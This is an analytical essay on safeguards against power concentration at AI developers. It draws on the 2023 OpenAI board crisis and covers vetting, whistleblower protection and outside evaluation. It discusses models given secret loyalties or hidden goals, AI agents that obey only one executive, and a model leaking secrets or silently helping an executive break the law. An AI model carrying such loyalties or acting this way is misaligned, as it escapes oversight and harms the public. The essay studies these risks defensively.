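Companies also can't punish people as dictators do. In the example above, if a minister would lose only a third as much from a failed betrayal as he would gain from a successful one, he would join any plot with more than a 25 percent chance of success. Even the minister with no judgement would then betray the ruler. A founder can protect herself from this with special voting shares or loyal directors.

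Competition discourages founders from hiring only for loyalty. A founder who surrounds herself with mediocre researchers will soon fall behind other developers, so she has to hire some people who are able to challenge her. This gives outsiders a little protection, but a highly capable AI agent that obeys only her could remove it, because she would no longer have to choose between loyalty and competence.

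### Five days at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the formal power to do this because OpenAI began as a non-profit and left the non-profit's board in charge when it created a company in 2019 to raise money from investors. Fortune (2023) reported that the investors had to sign a commitment that OpenAI's founding charter came first.

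Most of OpenAI's staff wanted Altman back and signed a letter to the board threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the three directors still holding out reversed his dismissal and resigned. About 500 employees had signed when the letter became public on Monday 20 November, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By the end of that day, 747 of the 770 employees, or 97 percent, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The board agreed to Altman's return the next day, and most of the directors who had dismissed him later left.

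OpenAI's staff prevailed over the board, despite its formal authority, because they were indispensable and had somewhere else to go. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had moved to hire Altman, which made their threat to leave credible. If the researchers and engineers had left, the board would have controlled little more than a name, some contracts and models that few people could maintain.

The number of signatures does not show that 97 percent of the staff trusted Altman. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was the first to sign even though she had earlier complained to the board about his management, 中国企业家杂志 reports. She later testified that he sometimes deceived her and told different people opposite things. But she had feared that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,'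 distrust* (2026).

Sutskever had spent about a year collecting evidence of what he saw as Altman's dishonesty, and as a director he voted to remove Altman. Three days later he signed the letter too. He told the court in May 2026 that he thought the company would be destroyed if he didn't. Other employees may have signed because they admired Altman, wanted to protect the value of their shares, or saw that nearly all their colleagues had signed.

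Murati's position shows how much power a person can have without fully recognising it. The board made her interim chief executive, and she used the position to work for Altman's return. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed him, testified that Murati was watching to see which side would win without realising that she was deciding the outcome.

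The crisis is strong evidence that employees can overrule a board, but much weaker evidence that they will restrain a chief executive, because they protected one from the people whose job was to supervise him. The same kind of revolt could stop a reckless leader or protect him, depending on what the staff believe. Whom a company admits and who chooses to stay therefore partly determine the outcome.

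Employees have used their influence against management too. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, October 2026) reports on internal messages about a dispute that the president lost to his staff.

### When AI agents do the work

A threat to resign is powerful only if the company needs the people who make it. At Anthropic, AI agents already work far more hours than the employees who direct them, although an agent's hour may be worth much less than a person's, and people still choose and check much of the work. If this trend continues and machines do most of the labour, a letter like the one at OpenAI might achieve less.

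If people do all of a company's work and 97 percent of them leave, the company can do about 3 percent of what it did before. If AI agents did 90 percent of the work and could carry on alone, the same walkout would leave the company with about 90 percent of its output. An executive could then wait months for a better settlement, or let the staff go.

At first, the agents probably could not work without people, and the few who understood how to direct them might become even harder to replace than engineers are today. If 30 people kept thousands of agents working, 20 resignations could stop the company. Employees' power might therefore become concentrated in a small group before it disappeared, and the company would need to vet that group for much more than spying.

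Automation also reduces the number of people who know what is going on. If agents that never objected did the work of 18 of the 20 people in the earlier example, a dangerous order would be as likely to go unchallenged as if the company had cut the group to two. This would be true even if nobody had chosen the remaining two for their loyalty to the founder.

It is less clear whether the board or the chief executive would benefit. In 2023, Altman's supporters at OpenAI could leave and take their skills with them, whereas AI agents would stay on the company's computers and follow whoever had authority over them. If the board could change the passwords and the agents obeyed the new chief executive, a dismissal like Altman's might succeed easily. If the agents obeyed only the old chief executive, the board might not be able to remove him. The outcome would depend on choices about model specs and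 account permissions made long before the crisis.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that employees keep their influence over AI development even after machines can replace them. A company could reserve certain decisions for people, such as changing whose instructions a model follows, and require several teams to approve them. This would be less efficient than letting AI agents decide, so a company under pressure from competitors would be tempted to drop the rule. The rule would therefore be safer in a contract or a law than in a staff handbook.

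### Boards that vet executives

Ordinary vetting is least effective for executives, although they can do the most damage. The board could vet them instead, by hiring an investigator who reports only to the independent directors and repeating the check every year or two. The investigator would look at an executive's debts and outside businesses, as for any sensitive job, and compare what the executive told the board with the company's records.

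Murati's testimony includes an example of what such a check might catch. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, and that she did not believe him, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. This is one former colleague's account. Whether or not it is accurate, a company could prevent the problem by requiring its lawyers to send any exemption directly to the safety board in writing, so that nobody has to judge whether an executive is being honest.

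Davidson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to security and want controls that work against even the most senior people. These include logs of how executives use models that lack safeguards, and a requirement that several people approve anyone's access to them. A chief executive might resent needing approval, but she would have to justify removing the rule to people who could see that she wanted it gone.

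The board must also be able to act on what it learns. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had concerns about Altman but could not persuade staff or investors. Murati pressed them for a fuller justification, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he never got a clear explanation. Sutskever himself said the process "seemed rushed". A board could prepare better by agreeing in advance on an interim leader and on what evidence it could share.

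Even a well-prepared board will hesitate to act against an executive if its only option is dismissal. It could have smaller measures available, such as removing the executive's access to unreleased models or requiring a second signature on certain orders. A company does much the same when it moves an engineer with an unresolved foreign tie to another project. A board that vets executives also needs vetting, preferably by people the executives did not choose.

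### Criteria set by more than one body

If the founder's company had needed someone else to approve its hiring criteria, those criteria would probably not have included loyalty to her. An outside panel could share the task with the security team. Employees might choose some of its members, and a regulator or an independent trust could choose others.

It is better for the two bodies to agree on published criteria in advance than to share decisions about individuals. The security team can then apply the criteria, and the panel can hear appeals. Suppose each body would detect 80 percent of hostile applicants, and their mistakes are independent. If the company needed both to agree before rejecting anyone, it would catch 64 percent. If either could reject an applicant, the company would catch 96 percent, but it would also turn away more honest people, and each body could exclude its critics.

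The criteria should concern conduct, such as lying about a second job or copying files without permission. Questions about whether someone admires the founder or has criticised the company should be off limits. Applying the criteria will still take some judgement, so an unscrupulous manager could find a respectable reason to reject a critic. The panel might notice this if it could compare the people rejected with those admitted.

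A second vetting body helps little if it depends on the same person as the first, as when a founder appoints the panel. A government would be more independent of the founder, but officials have their own interests, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that they may confuse criticism with a security risk. Splitting the power to admit people and partners among several bodies slows decisions but makes it harder for any one body to fill a company with its own supporters.

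Davidson and colleagues suggest dividing the work of training AI systems so that separate teams write the model spec, turn it into training data and train the model. Someone who wanted to give the model a secret loyalty would then have to deceive or recruit people in other teams.

### Protecting whistleblowers

Whistleblowers can act when boards and panels don't know anything is wrong. The Information reports that US federal rules forbid companies to retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing, and that California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's AI Act have protections specifically for staff at AI companies. OpenAI updated its whistleblower policy after Anthropic took similar steps. But both companies, among others, had lobbied against laws with such protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. When a Berlin group, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, asked AI companies to publish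 their whistleblower policies, one responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

AI companies are right to worry about trade secrets, because a spy could claim to be a whistleblower. A protected channel to a regulator or an independent inspector would mostly solve this problem, since employees could report wrongdoing without publishing the company's research.

Protection against retaliation is hard to enforce when a company has other grounds for dismissing someone. In October 2026, OpenAI fired members of its safety team who had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three former employees published a letter responding to allegations about their dismissal, and that OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. Outsiders can't easily judge such disputes because the company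 holds most of the evidence. An independent reviewer with access to the personnel files would help both sides, since a company that had acted properly could prove it.

Automation is a more serious limit, because there is no witness for the law to protect if AI agents did the work and only the executive who gave the order knew about it.

AI systems could also report wrongdoing. Davidson and colleagues propose configuring them to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. Pistillo and colleagues, who want governments to treat AI models as potential insiders, list whistleblowing among the behaviours that could amount to an unauthorised disclosure. Both positions are reasonable, because a model that sends secrets to a journalist after misunderstanding an order is a security problem, and one that silently helps an executive break the law is worse. Developers could resolve much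 of this conflict by deciding in advance what a model may report and to whom, as employers do for people. Whoever writes the reporting rule would again decide whom it protects, so an executive should not be able to change it alone.

### Evaluators from outside

Outside evaluators depend less than employees do on the goodwill of a company's leaders. With enough access, they can test whether a model has hidden objectives and compare a developer's security claims with its practices. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, researchers gave teams a model with a hidden goal. Every team that could examine the model's training data found the goal, but a team that could only question the model did not.

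If a developer is far ahead of everyone else, evaluators with access to its models may still miss a hidden loyalty because their tools are weaker. They might also have to use the developer's own AI systems to examine the models, and those systems could have the same loyalty. Several developers with similar abilities could check each other's work more effectively, unless they had all relied on the same supplier.

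Outside evaluation with full access is probably the most useful of the four remedies against secret loyalties, because evaluators can examine the model without relying on anyone to confess. It can't stop an executive from openly ordering a model to serve her. Stopping that requires a board willing to remove her and employees who won't side with her against the board.

A leader determined to seize power could try to dismantle any of these protections. Davidson and colleagues think the protections are still worth having, partly because a leader may consider taking power only when an easy opportunity appears. They also point out that leaders don't yet know which of them would end up in control, so each has a reason to accept limits that would bind the others too. That reason will weaken once one developer is clearly ahead.
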